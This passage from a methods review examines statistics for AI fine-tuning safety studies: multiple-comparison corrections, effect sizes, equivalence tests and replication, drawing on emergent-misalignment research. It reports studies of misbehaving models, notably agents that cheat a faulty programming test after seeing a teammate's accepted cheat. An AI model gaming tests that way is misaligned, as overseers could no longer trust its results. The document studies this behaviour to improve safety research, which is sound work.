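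When researchers instead test whether a mitigation works, a false positive is the dangerous error, because developers would rely on a protection that does nothing. A claim that one of several mitigations restores safety should therefore remain significant after Holm's correction. But a researcher screening harm categories for damage could reasonably use Benjamini–Hochberg, or no correction if a second study will check the results.

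### Correction with the wrong standard error

Both procedures assume that each p-value is correct on its own, so they can't repair a test that treats prompts as replicates of a fine-tuning condition. In the invented example of two equally safe datasets with one training run each, the prompt-level test understated the standard error by a factor of about 2.07. Bonferroni's threshold for eight tests is 2.73 standard errors. With the understated figure, a difference of 2.73/2.07 = 1.32 true standard errors is enough to pass, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 0.6%.

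In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in bias audits, which often claim that a model treats a combination of identities, such as Muslim women, differently from what each identity alone would predict. They built 150 datasets in which no combination had any effect of its own, and tested 738 subgroups in each. The usual criterion flagged an average of 66 subgroups per dataset. Its significance test checked whether identity had any effect at all, so the effect of a single identity was enough to trigger it. A method whose null hypothesis matched the claim, and which controlled the family-wise error rate, flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset. Even that method raised a false flag in 20% of datasets when the answers were rounded to a questionnaire scale.

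Adding benchmarks doesn't solve the problem of relying on a single training run, because every benchmark tests the same models. Suppose chance in training makes one model more compliant by the same amount on each of eight benchmarks. In the invented example, this shared effect accounts for 0.0018 of the total variance of about 0.0023, so the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.77. A researcher who finds that model A did worse on six of the eight may have measured the effect of one lucky or unlucky run six times.

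Benchmarks also overlap in what they measure. In *ProactBench*, 13 of the 15 pairs of existing benchmarks were significantly correlated across the 16 models even after Holm's correction. Similar results on two correlated benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than similar results on two independent ones.

With several runs per condition, a permutation test can account for both variation between runs and correlation between benchmarks. For each possible assignment of condition labels to runs, the researcher calculates t on all eight benchmarks and records only the largest absolute value. A benchmark shows a significant difference if its observed t, ignoring sign, is larger than at least 95% of these maximums. Each reassignment keeps a run's eight scores together, so it preserves the correlation between benchmarks. With five runs per condition, eight separate permutation tests could never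 pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00625, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

### Questions, checkpoints and rules chosen after the results

Corrections for multiple comparisons account only for the tests a researcher counts, not for choices made after looking at the data, such as which questions to keep. In Betley and colleagues' first study of emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the eight main questions and 6% on the 48 fixed in advance. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues had picked the eight after the fact for "showcasing interesting behavior". Part of the drop may come from a different mix of topics, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

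*Nature* published the referees' reports on that study in a *Peer Review File*. One referee found the data valid and well presented, and recommended acceptance. Another thought the methods were otherwise strong but wanted more questions, "given how much misalignment drops on the preregistered prompts". This referee also noted that models other than GPT-4o had rates of about 3% or less on those prompts, and asked for a table of exact sample sizes and confidence intervals.

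Betley and colleagues replied that their main contribution was showing that the phenomenon exists. They considered its exact size less important because it varies with the model and the prompt. They had used the 48 questions to check that the effect was not an artefact of the other eight, and it persisted. They added that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates of misalignment than GPT-4o on the same 48 questions, and that misalignment also rose on two existing benchmarks.

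This is a good answer for the claim that emergent misalignment exists. It is weaker for later studies that compare how strongly different conditions produce it, because those comparisons depend on the size of the effect. Betley and colleagues cite the reuse of their eight questions in follow-up work as a sign that researchers accept them, but the original selection also affects the results of each study that reuses them. Questions that drew striking answers from one fine-tuned model may exaggerate differences between others, or miss kinds of misalignment that the first model didn't show.

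Researchers can also select checkpoints by their results. Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. For each run that became misaligned, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart and treated that checkpoint as safe. In five of seven runs, it retained at least 90% of the performance on the coding task.

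This search favours checkpoints where the test missed a real effect. Suppose four checkpoints are all misaligned, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting this at each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one checkpoint will look safe, and the search will find it. Checkpoints from one run share some of their errors, so the true figure is probably lower. The evidence for some of the checkpoints that looked safe is still convincing. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. Testing each selected checkpoint on new prompts would show which of the others are safe.

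Some choices affect the result without adding a visible test. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited his own study of how consistently eight models extract the structure of a prompt. He had measured some prompts more than once, and two equally defensible rules for combining the results gave different values for four of the eight models and moved the overall figure by 7 percentage points. In another analysis, he had described a tolerance as relative but programmed it as absolute. One version classed 80 of 98 cases as stable and the other 50.

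Lin warns that language models make this kind of search unusually easy because generating answers costs little. A researcher can try dozens of prompt formats, temperatures and rules for reading the answers, then present the one significant combination as if it had been planned. Readers can't correct for the other attempts unless they know how many there were.

### Why selected effects shrink

An effect that a researcher picks for its size will usually be smaller on retest, even when it is real. Suppose that eight mitigations each reduce the harmfulness rate by 2 points, and that a separate experiment estimates each reduction with a standard error of 2.3 points. On average, the largest of the eight independent estimates will be about 5.3 points, which is 1.4 standard errors above the true value. A second study of the same mitigation will, on average, find a reduction of only 2 points, because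 the researcher chose the mitigation for a high estimate that was partly due to chance.

Selecting by significance has the same effect. With a standard error of 2.3 points, an estimate must exceed 4.5 points to be significant. If the true reduction is 3 points, about a quarter of studies will find a significant reduction, and their estimates will average 5.9 points. If only those studies were published, the effect would appear about twice as large as it is. Benjamini and Hochberg cite surveys of medical journals that found such exaggeration in trials with many outcomes.

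Shrinkage depends on how much of the variation is noise. If the true effects differ widely and the study measures each one precisely, the largest estimate will probably be close to correct. But shrinkage can be substantial even for a clear effect. For example, one of Kaplan's effects fell from 18 to 12 points on new questions.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this exaggeration, and can increase it. A stricter threshold lets fewer false positives through, but real effects also need even larger estimates to pass. In the example with a true reduction of 3 points, only estimates above 6.3 points would pass Bonferroni's threshold for eight tests.

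### Fixing the outcome in advance

A researcher can avoid much of the loss of statistical power from correction by naming one primary outcome before seeing the data. In the example with eight harm categories, if the researcher had named the category with a p-value of 0.021, that result would be significant at 0.05 without correction, because the main claim would depend on one test. If the primary category had been the one at 0.31, the study would have found no significant effect on its main question, and the category at 0.004 would be a lead for a later study. For a general claim about safety, a natural primary outcome is the average harmfulness rate over all categories.

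Medical regulators accept this approach. According to *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from the Australian medicines regulator (TGA), multiplicity is not a concern when researchers define the primary variables beforehand and treat all secondary ones as supportive. Some machine learning papers use a similar structure. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which aligns numerical time series with language, names ten primary comparisons between its model and other systems and applies Holm's correction to those, leaving its secondary comparisons outside that family.

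Preregistration means writing down a dated plan before collecting the data. For a fine-tuning study, the plan should give the number of training runs and the rule for replacing failed ones. It should also specify the checkpoint to evaluate, the prompts, the judge and its instructions, any cut-offs, the treatment of incoherent answers, and the statistical test. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did.

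In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy cheating from one another. The agents, mostly instances of a single OpenAI model, worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the sample size, primary outcome, comparisons, analysis code and predicted range for the result. Vaid chose the sample sizes, usually 84 agents per condition, using power simulations based on earlier experiments. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

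Vaid applied Holm's correction to the comparisons within each experiment and dated any changes. Vaid later pooled several experiments, and wrote the plan for that analysis before fitting the first pooled model, but treats only the preregistered tests as confirmatory. The paper also reports comparisons that showed little effect. For example, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheating agent recommended its method in a chat message, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

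Correcting within each experiment doesn't control the chance of a false positive across all of them. If none of the effects were real, 17 independent experiments would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false positive. This hardly affects the main results, which are far too large to be chance, but it matters for the smaller ones. Vaid intends to release the protocols with the published article, and readers can't compare the plans with the results until then.

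Preregistration also doesn't ensure that the analysis counts the right units. In most of Vaid's experiments, the 84 agents in a condition came from six attempts at each of 14 problems. The analysis adjusts for differences in problem difficulty, but a claim about programming problems in general still rests on about 14 of them. The models had fixed weights, so variation between training runs was not an issue. In a fine-tuning study, a preregistered test that treated answers, rather than training runs, as independent units would still be pseudo-replication.

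When a result suggests a new hypothesis, the researcher needs new data to test it. An easy way to get it is to split the prompts at random before the analysis, look for differences in one half, and test the most interesting ones on the other. Chance variation in the first half's prompts then can't favor the selected categories in the test. Both halves come from the same models, though, so confirming an effect of the dataset also requires new fine-tuning runs.

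Finally, researchers can publish the estimate and uncorrected p-value for every test they ran, including tests of configurations they abandoned. Readers with a different question can then define their own family of tests and correct for it.

### The objection to correcting exploratory work

Some researchers reject routine correction altogether. The best-known argument comes from Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. He objects that correction reduces false positives but makes researchers miss more real effects. He also argues that correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", the assumption that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, while empirical research assumes the opposite, that nature follows regular laws that observation can reveal.

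The practical objection applies especially to early safety research. Nobody had predicted that training on insecure code would lead a model to praise violence or give dangerous advice, so researchers could not have named that as the primary outcome in a protocol. They also could not have calculated a correction for every behaviour they might have noticed, and a strict correction might have led them to dismiss the finding.

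The argument about the universal null hypothesis is weaker. Frane points out that Bonferroni's correction and many similar methods control the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so a researcher can draw a conclusion about each category separately without assuming that chance explains all of them. Rothman's position is also hard to defend in large searches. Someone who examines 738 subgroups at the 0.05 level should expect about 37 false positives if no real differences exist, and can't identify them by judgement alone.

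Exploratory work does not need correction if researchers call it exploratory, disclose how many comparisons they made and retest the findings. Suppose a study screens 20 harm categories at the 0.05 level and repeats the test, with new runs and prompts, only in the categories that were significant. If no category has a real effect, the first stage will produce one false positive on average. The chance that any false positive survives the second stage is about 5%, the same family-wise error rate that the Bonferroni correction is designed to maintain.

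If each stage has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect will pass both stages 64% of the time. Under Bonferroni's threshold for 20 tests, the first study alone would detect it only 41% of the time. The second stage requires extra training runs, but it needs new prompts for only a few categories, and selection in the first stage doesn't inflate its effect estimates.

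## Reporting effect sizes and claims of no effect

A p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. Researchers can express that size in several ways, and the choice can make the same result look alarming or trivial. A claim that fine-tuning or a mitigation left safety unchanged needs a different kind of test, because a non-significant result doesn't support it.

### Points, ratios and odds

Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. According to Kaplan's summary, 0.68% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning. That is a rise of 0.61 percentage points, or nearly tenfold. The table compares this rise with the rise in a more common behaviour from Kaplan's own study, in which training on harmful medical advice raised a Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 12.9% to 37.7%.

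| Measure | Calculation | 0.07% to 0.68% | 12.9% to 37.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Rate after − rate before | 0.61 points | 24.8 points |
| Ratio | Rate after / rate before | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| Odds ratio | Ratio of the two values of p/(1 − p) | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Cohen's d | Difference / standard deviation of single answers | 0.10 | 0.60 |

By the ratio and the odds ratio, Dickson's effect is the larger one. By the difference and Cohen's d, it is much smaller.

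The difference shows how many more harmful answers to expect, here one extra in every 164 answers, but not the rate before the increase. A rise of 0.61 points from 40% would be hard to notice, while the same rise from 0.07% makes a behaviour the model almost never showed about ten times as common.

The ratio doesn't show how rare the behaviour still is, and it is imprecise when the rate before fine-tuning is close to zero. Suppose each rate came from 4,000 independent answers, with three misaligned answers before fine-tuning and 27 after. The 95% interval would run from 0.3 to 0.9 points for the difference, but from about 3 to 30 for the ratio. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The share of answers that were not misaligned fell from 99.93% to 99.32%, a ratio of 0.99.

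Swapping the outcomes only inverts an odds ratio, and logistic models estimate odds ratios directly. Readers tend to mistake them for ratios of rates, though. This matters little when both rates are low, but in the Qwen example, an odds ratio of 4.1 could lead them to think compliance quadrupled when it roughly tripled.

A percentage reduction is also a ratio, and it doesn't show how much remains. Schreiber and Goldstein report that a lower learning rate eliminated 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment after training on insecure code. The gap between this model and the secure-code model shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on their ten-point scale, but 0.56 is larger than the average gap in seven of their twelve open models. Reporting both rates, with the number of answers for each, lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

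### What a standardised effect divides by

Cohen's d divides a difference by a standard deviation to make results on different scales comparable. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so Dickson's tenfold rise would fall below the threshold for a small effect.

The effect size d depends on the spread of the scores as much as on the difference between the averages. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o on their 240 sentence completions and on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. Training on insecure code instead of secure code lowered the average score by 13.4 points out of 100 on the completions and by 11.7 on the questions, yet d was smaller for the completions (0.60) than for the questions (0.78). The wider spread of scores on the completions (a standard deviation of about 22 points instead of 15) explains this better than Schreiber and Goldstein's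 suggestion that d was smaller because nobody had picked the completions for striking answers, since the raw difference was slightly larger on the completions.

A study of fine-tuning conditions has several standard deviations that could serve as the denominator of d. Suppose two datasets produce harmfulness rates near 50% that differ by 5 points, with the other values taken from the invented example used for planning. The standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer is 50 points, which gives a d of 0.10. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the gap across prompts, 20 points, gives 0.25. If each training run answers 440 prompts once, the runs' average rates have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and d is 1.5. If each run answers only 50 prompts, that standard deviation rises to 5.4 points and d falls to 0.9, even though the datasets are the same.

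*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes the same problem in psychology experiments that show words to people. An effect size calculated across people depends on how many words the researcher averaged for each person, and one calculated across words depends on the number of people. The tutorial recommends including every source of variance in the denominator, so that the value doesn't depend on the sample size. In a fine-tuning study, those sources would be runs, prompts and single answers. Reports should give the difference in percentage points first, because it is easier to interpret, and state the denominator of any standardised effect.

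### Showing the runs and the kinds of harm

The most informative figure for such a study shows one point per training run, grouped by condition. Fraser and colleagues instead draw a band from the lowest to the highest of their five runs, which readers may mistake for a confidence interval. Going from five runs to twenty widens such a band from an average of 2.3 standard deviations to 3.7, while the full width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean shrinks from about 2.5 to 0.9. The researcher should also give the difference between conditions beside the points, with an interval based on the runs.

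An average can hide the fact that a recipe is usually safe but occasionally very harmful. Suppose nine of ten runs have a misalignment rate of 2% and the tenth has a rate of 40%. The average is 5.8%, which doesn't describe any of the runs. A developer who plans to train once would learn more from the share of runs above a stated threshold, such as 10%. In this example the share is one in ten, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%. Even if none of five runs exceeded the threshold, the interval would extend to 52%. The researcher should set the threshold before seeing the results, because a threshold chosen afterwards can be placed to include or exclude a particular run.

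Overall rates can also hide changes in one kind of harm. In a preliminary test of seven traits, Kaplan's model trained on harmful advice gave aligned answers 2.6 percentage points less often overall, which was within the noise. But aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points (12 when retested on new questions). Across the eight questions put to GPT-4o, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models also varied widely. It was 32 points when the model was asked for its wish and 2 points when a user said she had had enough of her husband.

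A breakdown by category needs its own intervals. Each SORRY-Bench category has only 10 prompts, so one answer moves a single run's rate by 10 points. Rates for the benchmark's four broader domains are steadier.

Fraser and colleagues also show that answers counted equally in a harmfulness rate can differ in severity. They scored answers to hate-speech requests with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The vague remark about the economy that counted as compliance with a request for insults scored 0.04, while a fine-tuned Mistral model's answer to the same request scored 0.90. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average toxicity of the Mistral model's compliant answers. The Llama model complied more often, but its compliant answers were not much more toxic than before.

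### Ceiling effects

A test has a ceiling when models score so close to the maximum that it can show little difference between them. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of GPT-4o on secure code and another on insecure code. The first refused 99.0% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and the second refused 98.1%, but the models differed by 23 points on a test of deception. A study that used only StrongREJECT could have reported that training on insecure code left safety almost unchanged.

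A ceiling can also make one effect look different in two models. Suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 2.7 in both. A model that was safe 98% of the time falls to 94.8%, a loss of about 3 points, while one that was safe 70% of the time falls to 46%, a loss of about 24 points. The first model looks less susceptible to the training when the effect is measured in points, but the two look equally susceptible when it is measured as an odds ratio. Neither scale is always right, so a claim that one model is more susceptible than another is stronger when it holds on both.

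A finer scoring scale doesn't necessarily help. Kaplan rescored answers on a scale of 1 to 7 to look for partial changes, but 97% of the control model's answers to the self-interest questions scored 7. Questions that the starting model answers both ways work better, as they do for rare behaviours.

### Testing a claim of no effect

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a comparison can give p > 0.05 either because any difference is too small to matter or because the study was too small or noisy to detect a meaningful one. The p-value can't distinguish between these cases. Suppose a mitigation raises a model's compliance with harmful requests by 5 percentage points, and researchers test it with five runs per condition and 440 prompts. If the estimated standard error is 2.3 points, the observed difference must exceed about 5.3 points to be significant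 with so few runs, so slightly more than half of such studies would miss the harm. Training fewer models would make the harm even easier to miss, so a non-significant difference isn't proof of safety.

The error is common in other fields. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) searched one psychology journal for the phrase "no effect" and found it in 108 articles, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result.

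No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can show that the difference is smaller than some amount. The researcher first sets an equivalence bound m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference is −m or lower and that it is m or higher. With an observed difference D,

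t_lower = (D + m)/SE and t_upper = (D − m)/SE.

The researcher can claim equivalence if t_lower is above the one-sided 5% critical value and t_upper is below the negative of that value. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses 5% on one side.

Suppose a mitigation's average harmfulness rate is 0.8 points higher than the control's, and the bound is 3 points. With five runs per condition, there are eight degrees of freedom and the critical value is 1.86.

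| Standard error | t_lower | t_upper | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 3.8 | −2.2 | −1.1 to 2.7 points | Equivalent within 3 points |
| 2.3 points | 1.7 | −1.0 | −3.5 to 5.1 points | Undetermined |

An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case, but only the first supports a claim that safety hardly changed.

A researcher concerned only with whether safety got worse needs just the test against an increase of m. A result can also be both significant and equivalent. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds, software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With about 60,000 scored answers, this drop was significant, but it also fell within the preregistered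 bound of 2 points.

Individual results can change even when the average barely does. Under the third scaffold, one model's score on a flattery test fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8, so an average over those two alone would show a change of 1 point. The same can happen across prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of compressing a Qwen model on 1,000 maths problems. The two versions differed in accuracy by only 0.58 points, but one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved 8.5%. In a safety test, a fine-tuned model might start complying with 40 requests and stop complying with 40 others. A report that safety is unchanged should give both counts.

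Equivalence claims need large studies. Lakens's formula requires an equivalence bound of at least 2.9 standard errors for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero. The design with five runs and 440 prompts could therefore support a claim of equivalence only within about 7 points. Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within 2 points for the two compressed models would take 2,730 problems. But that calculation uses a bound of 2.5 standard errors, which gives only a 60% chance of success when the true difference is zero. Lakens's formula gives about 3,780 problems.

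Leaving out variation between training runs is especially misleading in an equivalence test, because it makes the standard error too small and two recipes can then look interchangeable when they aren't. Suppose two datasets differ in their true average effect by 5 points, the equivalence bound is also 5 points, and the researcher trains one model on each dataset. A correct test would wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time. With the values in the invented example, a prompt-level test would do so about 11% of the time with 440 prompts and 37% of the time with 4,400.

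### Choosing the bound

The equivalence bound should be based on the consequences of a difference. Tomek and colleagues suggest, for example, asking what result would change a decision. AI safety has no standard bound like the one for generic drugs, which regulators accept as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's blood level to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

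When researchers have no other basis for choosing an equivalence bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for safety, because a low-powered study would get a wide bound, and researchers could then conclude that a harmful mitigation is harmless.

A bound in percentage points can also be far too wide for rare behaviour. Dickson's rise from 0.07% to 0.68% is within Gringras's 2 points, and so would be a rise to 2%, which is nearly thirtyfold. Even for common behaviour, the same bound allows different relative increases in harm depending on the starting rate. A 2-point loss of safety doubles the number of harmful answers from a model that was safe 98% of the time, but adds only about 7% if the model was safe 70% of the time. For a rare harm, the researcher should set the bound as a ratio or as a maximum acceptable rate.

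Researchers also need to state the bound before they see the results. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical bound stated in advance. A bound calculated afterwards is still informative, but it supports a weaker claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound, because it shows which effects the data rule out but not that the remaining ones are negligible. In one of the paper's replications, the data excluded only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

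### When a checkpoint counts as safe

Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping rule picks the latest checkpoint whose gap from the secure-code control is not significant (p ≥ 0.05), so it treats non-significance as safety. The rule favours checkpoints where the test happened to miss an effect, and it is more lenient when the test is less precise. With fewer prompts, it would pick later checkpoints as "safe", and these would retain more of the coding skill.

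The end-of-training results show how this rule can mislead. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points worse after fine-tuning on insecure code (p = 0.205), so that checkpoint counts as safe. Qwen3-235B had a smaller gap of 1.02 points with the same seed, but it counts as misaligned because its p-value was below 0.001. The 90% interval for the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base gap runs from about −0.4 to 3.1 points, and the upper end matches the gap in DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected open model in the study.

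A better rule would set a largest acceptable gap and choose the latest checkpoint where the upper end of the 90% interval is below that limit. This reverses the incentive, because a less precise test would find fewer safe checkpoints. The rule would also be hard to meet. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap of only 0.22 points in one of its final comparisons, but the upper end of the interval was about 0.56, so it would fail a limit of 0.5 points.

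Schreiber and Goldstein also tested two early-stopped models under system prompts (standing instructions to the model) meant to bring out misalignment. Under three such prompts, early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. For this model, stopping early mostly suppressed the misalignment in ordinary use. The evidence for early stopping is better in DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a prompt to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

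### One significant result and one that isn't

Researchers often test two mitigations against a control, find that only one has a significant effect, and conclude that it works better. That conclusion requires a direct test of the difference between the two mitigations. Suppose mitigation A lowers the harmfulness rate by 7 points (p = 0.005) and mitigation B lowers it by 3.2 points (p = 0.20), each with a standard error of 2.5 points and its own control. The difference between the two reductions is 3.8 points, with a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5. Its p-value is about 0.28, so the data don't show that A is better. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses the same pair of p-values to argue that the problem extends well beyond results close to the significance threshold.

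The labels in Schreiber and Goldstein's study have this problem. The study labels DeepSeek-V3.1-Base inconsistent because only one of its two seeds gave a significant gap, but the two gaps differ by only about 0.7 standard errors. The results differ more between seeds for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the study labels not misaligned rather than inconsistent. After fine-tuning on insecure code, that model scored 0.33 points worse with one seed and 0.37 points better with the other, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors.

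Sometimes a significant and a non-significant result do differ. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67, p = 0.012). They report that Dickson found the opposite among nine models of 1 to 32 billion weights (a correlation of −0.63, p = 0.07), and treat this as compatible with their result, partly because it was not significant. But comparing the two correlations directly gives a p-value of about 0.003. The trend may therefore differ between small and large models, although differences between the two tests could also explain the disagreement.

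### Kaplan's test with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's study of drift in fine-tuned models reports its precision and bounds its null results, and it also shows how narrow a well-supported null result can be. It began with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance. This shows that the intervals account properly for randomness in the answers, but not whether they account for variation between training runs, because both samples come from one run.

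The next experiment varied the share of harmful answers in Qwen3.5-9B's medical training data to create drift of known strength. The table shows the change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, compared with the model trained only on correct advice, and the share of new medical questions that drew harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change, reasoning on (points) | Change, reasoning off (points) | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
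|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the test could detect a change of about 3 points, and the 90% interval for the 75% model's change ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points. Kaplan therefore bounds the change at 2.9 points, well within the 5-point reference. By the usual standards, this is a strong null result. With reasoning off, however, the same model dropped 30 points, with a 95% interval of 21 to 40 points.

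The null result was correct for the setting in which Kaplan measured it, but it would have been wrong to conclude that training on 75% harmful advice left the model unchanged. Measurements of the model's internal activity were consistent with the test without reasoning. On a measure of power-seeking, the 75% model had moved 71% of the way from the control to the fully harmful model. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, lost 19 points with 75% harmful advice and 31 with 100%.

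A ceiling effect explains only part of the contrast. With reasoning on, the control gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time, which left little room for improvement but plenty for a decline. With reasoning off, the harmful training cut the odds of an aligned answer to about a fifth of the control's. The same odds ratio with reasoning on would have produced a drop of about 12 points, rather than the observed 1.2.

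In a separate experiment, very little reasoning removed most of the drop in the 75% model. The drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text), a limit that often cut the model off mid-thought. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning towards a harmful answer and then hiding it, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. The drop may have shrunk because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another possible explanation is that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again.

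Some of the study's null results are also inconclusive. With reasoning off, the 25% model's drop of 4.7 points was not significant (90% interval −9.2 to +0.3), but the larger drops at higher shares suggest that it was real. The test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could not detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points, so its finding of no change is very weak evidence that there was no effect.

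Kaplan acknowledges calculating the bounds and choosing the 5-point reference after the experiments, so they are exclusion bounds rather than formal claims of equivalence. The bounds also don't account for differences between server instances, which could be as large as the 2.9-point bound.

The main statistical limit is the number of training runs. Each harmful share had one run, except 75% and 100% for Qwen and 100% for Llama, and each model had a single control trained on correct medical advice. If a control's result were unusual by chance, it would shift every comparison that uses it. Qwen's second 75% run supports the null result with reasoning on, giving a bound of 4.3 points.

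The bound from the first 75% comparison depends on how much results vary between runs. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as Kaplan's two Qwen pairs suggest, the 90% interval widens to about −3.6 to +1.2 points and stays within the 5-point reference. If the standard deviation is 2 points, which those pairs can't rule out, the interval widens to about −6 to +4 points, and the result no longer supports a claim of equivalence within 5 points. The 30-point drop with reasoning off is much too large for variation of that size to explain.

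## Replicating a fine-tuning result

Repeating a study can mean anything from rescoring the same answers to having another team train new models on new data, and each kind of repetition tests a different claim. A mitigation may look just as good when a second judge scores the stored answers but fail when the model is trained again.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, distinguish reproducing a result (reanalysing the original data) from replicating it (collecting new data). Fine-tuning studies need a finer division because researchers can collect new data at several levels.

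| What is new | Claim that success supports | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the stored answers | The result doesn't depend on one scoring | The judge's errors or cut-offs produced the difference |
| Answers from the same checkpoints | These checkpoints differ on these prompts | Luck in the sampled answers, or a change in the software that runs the model |
| Prompts | These checkpoints differ on requests of this kind | The effect is limited to the first prompts, or the new ones measure something else |
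| Training seeds | The recipe has this effect on this base model with this dataset | The first run was unusual |
| Base models | The effect extends beyond one model | The effect depends on the model, and the first result may still be correct |
| Data of the same kind | The kind of data has this effect, not just one dataset | An incidental feature of the first dataset mattered |
| The team | The result doesn't depend on undocumented choices or one group's errors | Any of the above, or a difference in procedure |

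### Repeating the measurement

Rescoring, resampling and new prompts all use finished checkpoints, so they take little compute. When Schreiber and Goldstein had their judge score the same completions again, 94% of the scores were identical, so using a second judge or a human reader is a more demanding test.

Resampling the answers shows how much of a gap between conditions comes from chance. Fraser and colleagues ran their benchmark five times on both base and fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more. A researcher who checks only that the base model gives repeatable scores may therefore overestimate the precision of the comparison.

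A lower rate on new prompts is harder to interpret. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested emergently misaligned models on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They measured how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal activity. Answers were less harmful on prompts farther from the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts before plotting this trend and chose the model layer where it was strongest, so it is probably weaker for individual prompts. A result that shrinks on new prompts may be real but confined to requests that resemble the training data.

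### Five runs of one recipe

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, withdrew their most distinctive claim after repeating the training. Their study has the same statistical structure as a safety study, though it isn't about safety. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots to correct particular mistakes. One mistake was failing to click a filter for remote jobs on a copy of a job site. In an earlier draft, they reported 0 successes out of 14 across four attempts to train this click, and concluded that fine-tuning couldn't fix the problem.

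They then trained five models with one of those methods, each with a different seed, and tested them on 21 screens from new attempts at the task. The models clicked correctly on 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 of the screens, compared with 0.05 for the untrained model. Sahu and Pandey conclude that the earlier zero was an unlucky draw. That is plausible, but a change in the test may also have contributed. On screens from the training data, the rates averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so a score of zero would be unlikely there.

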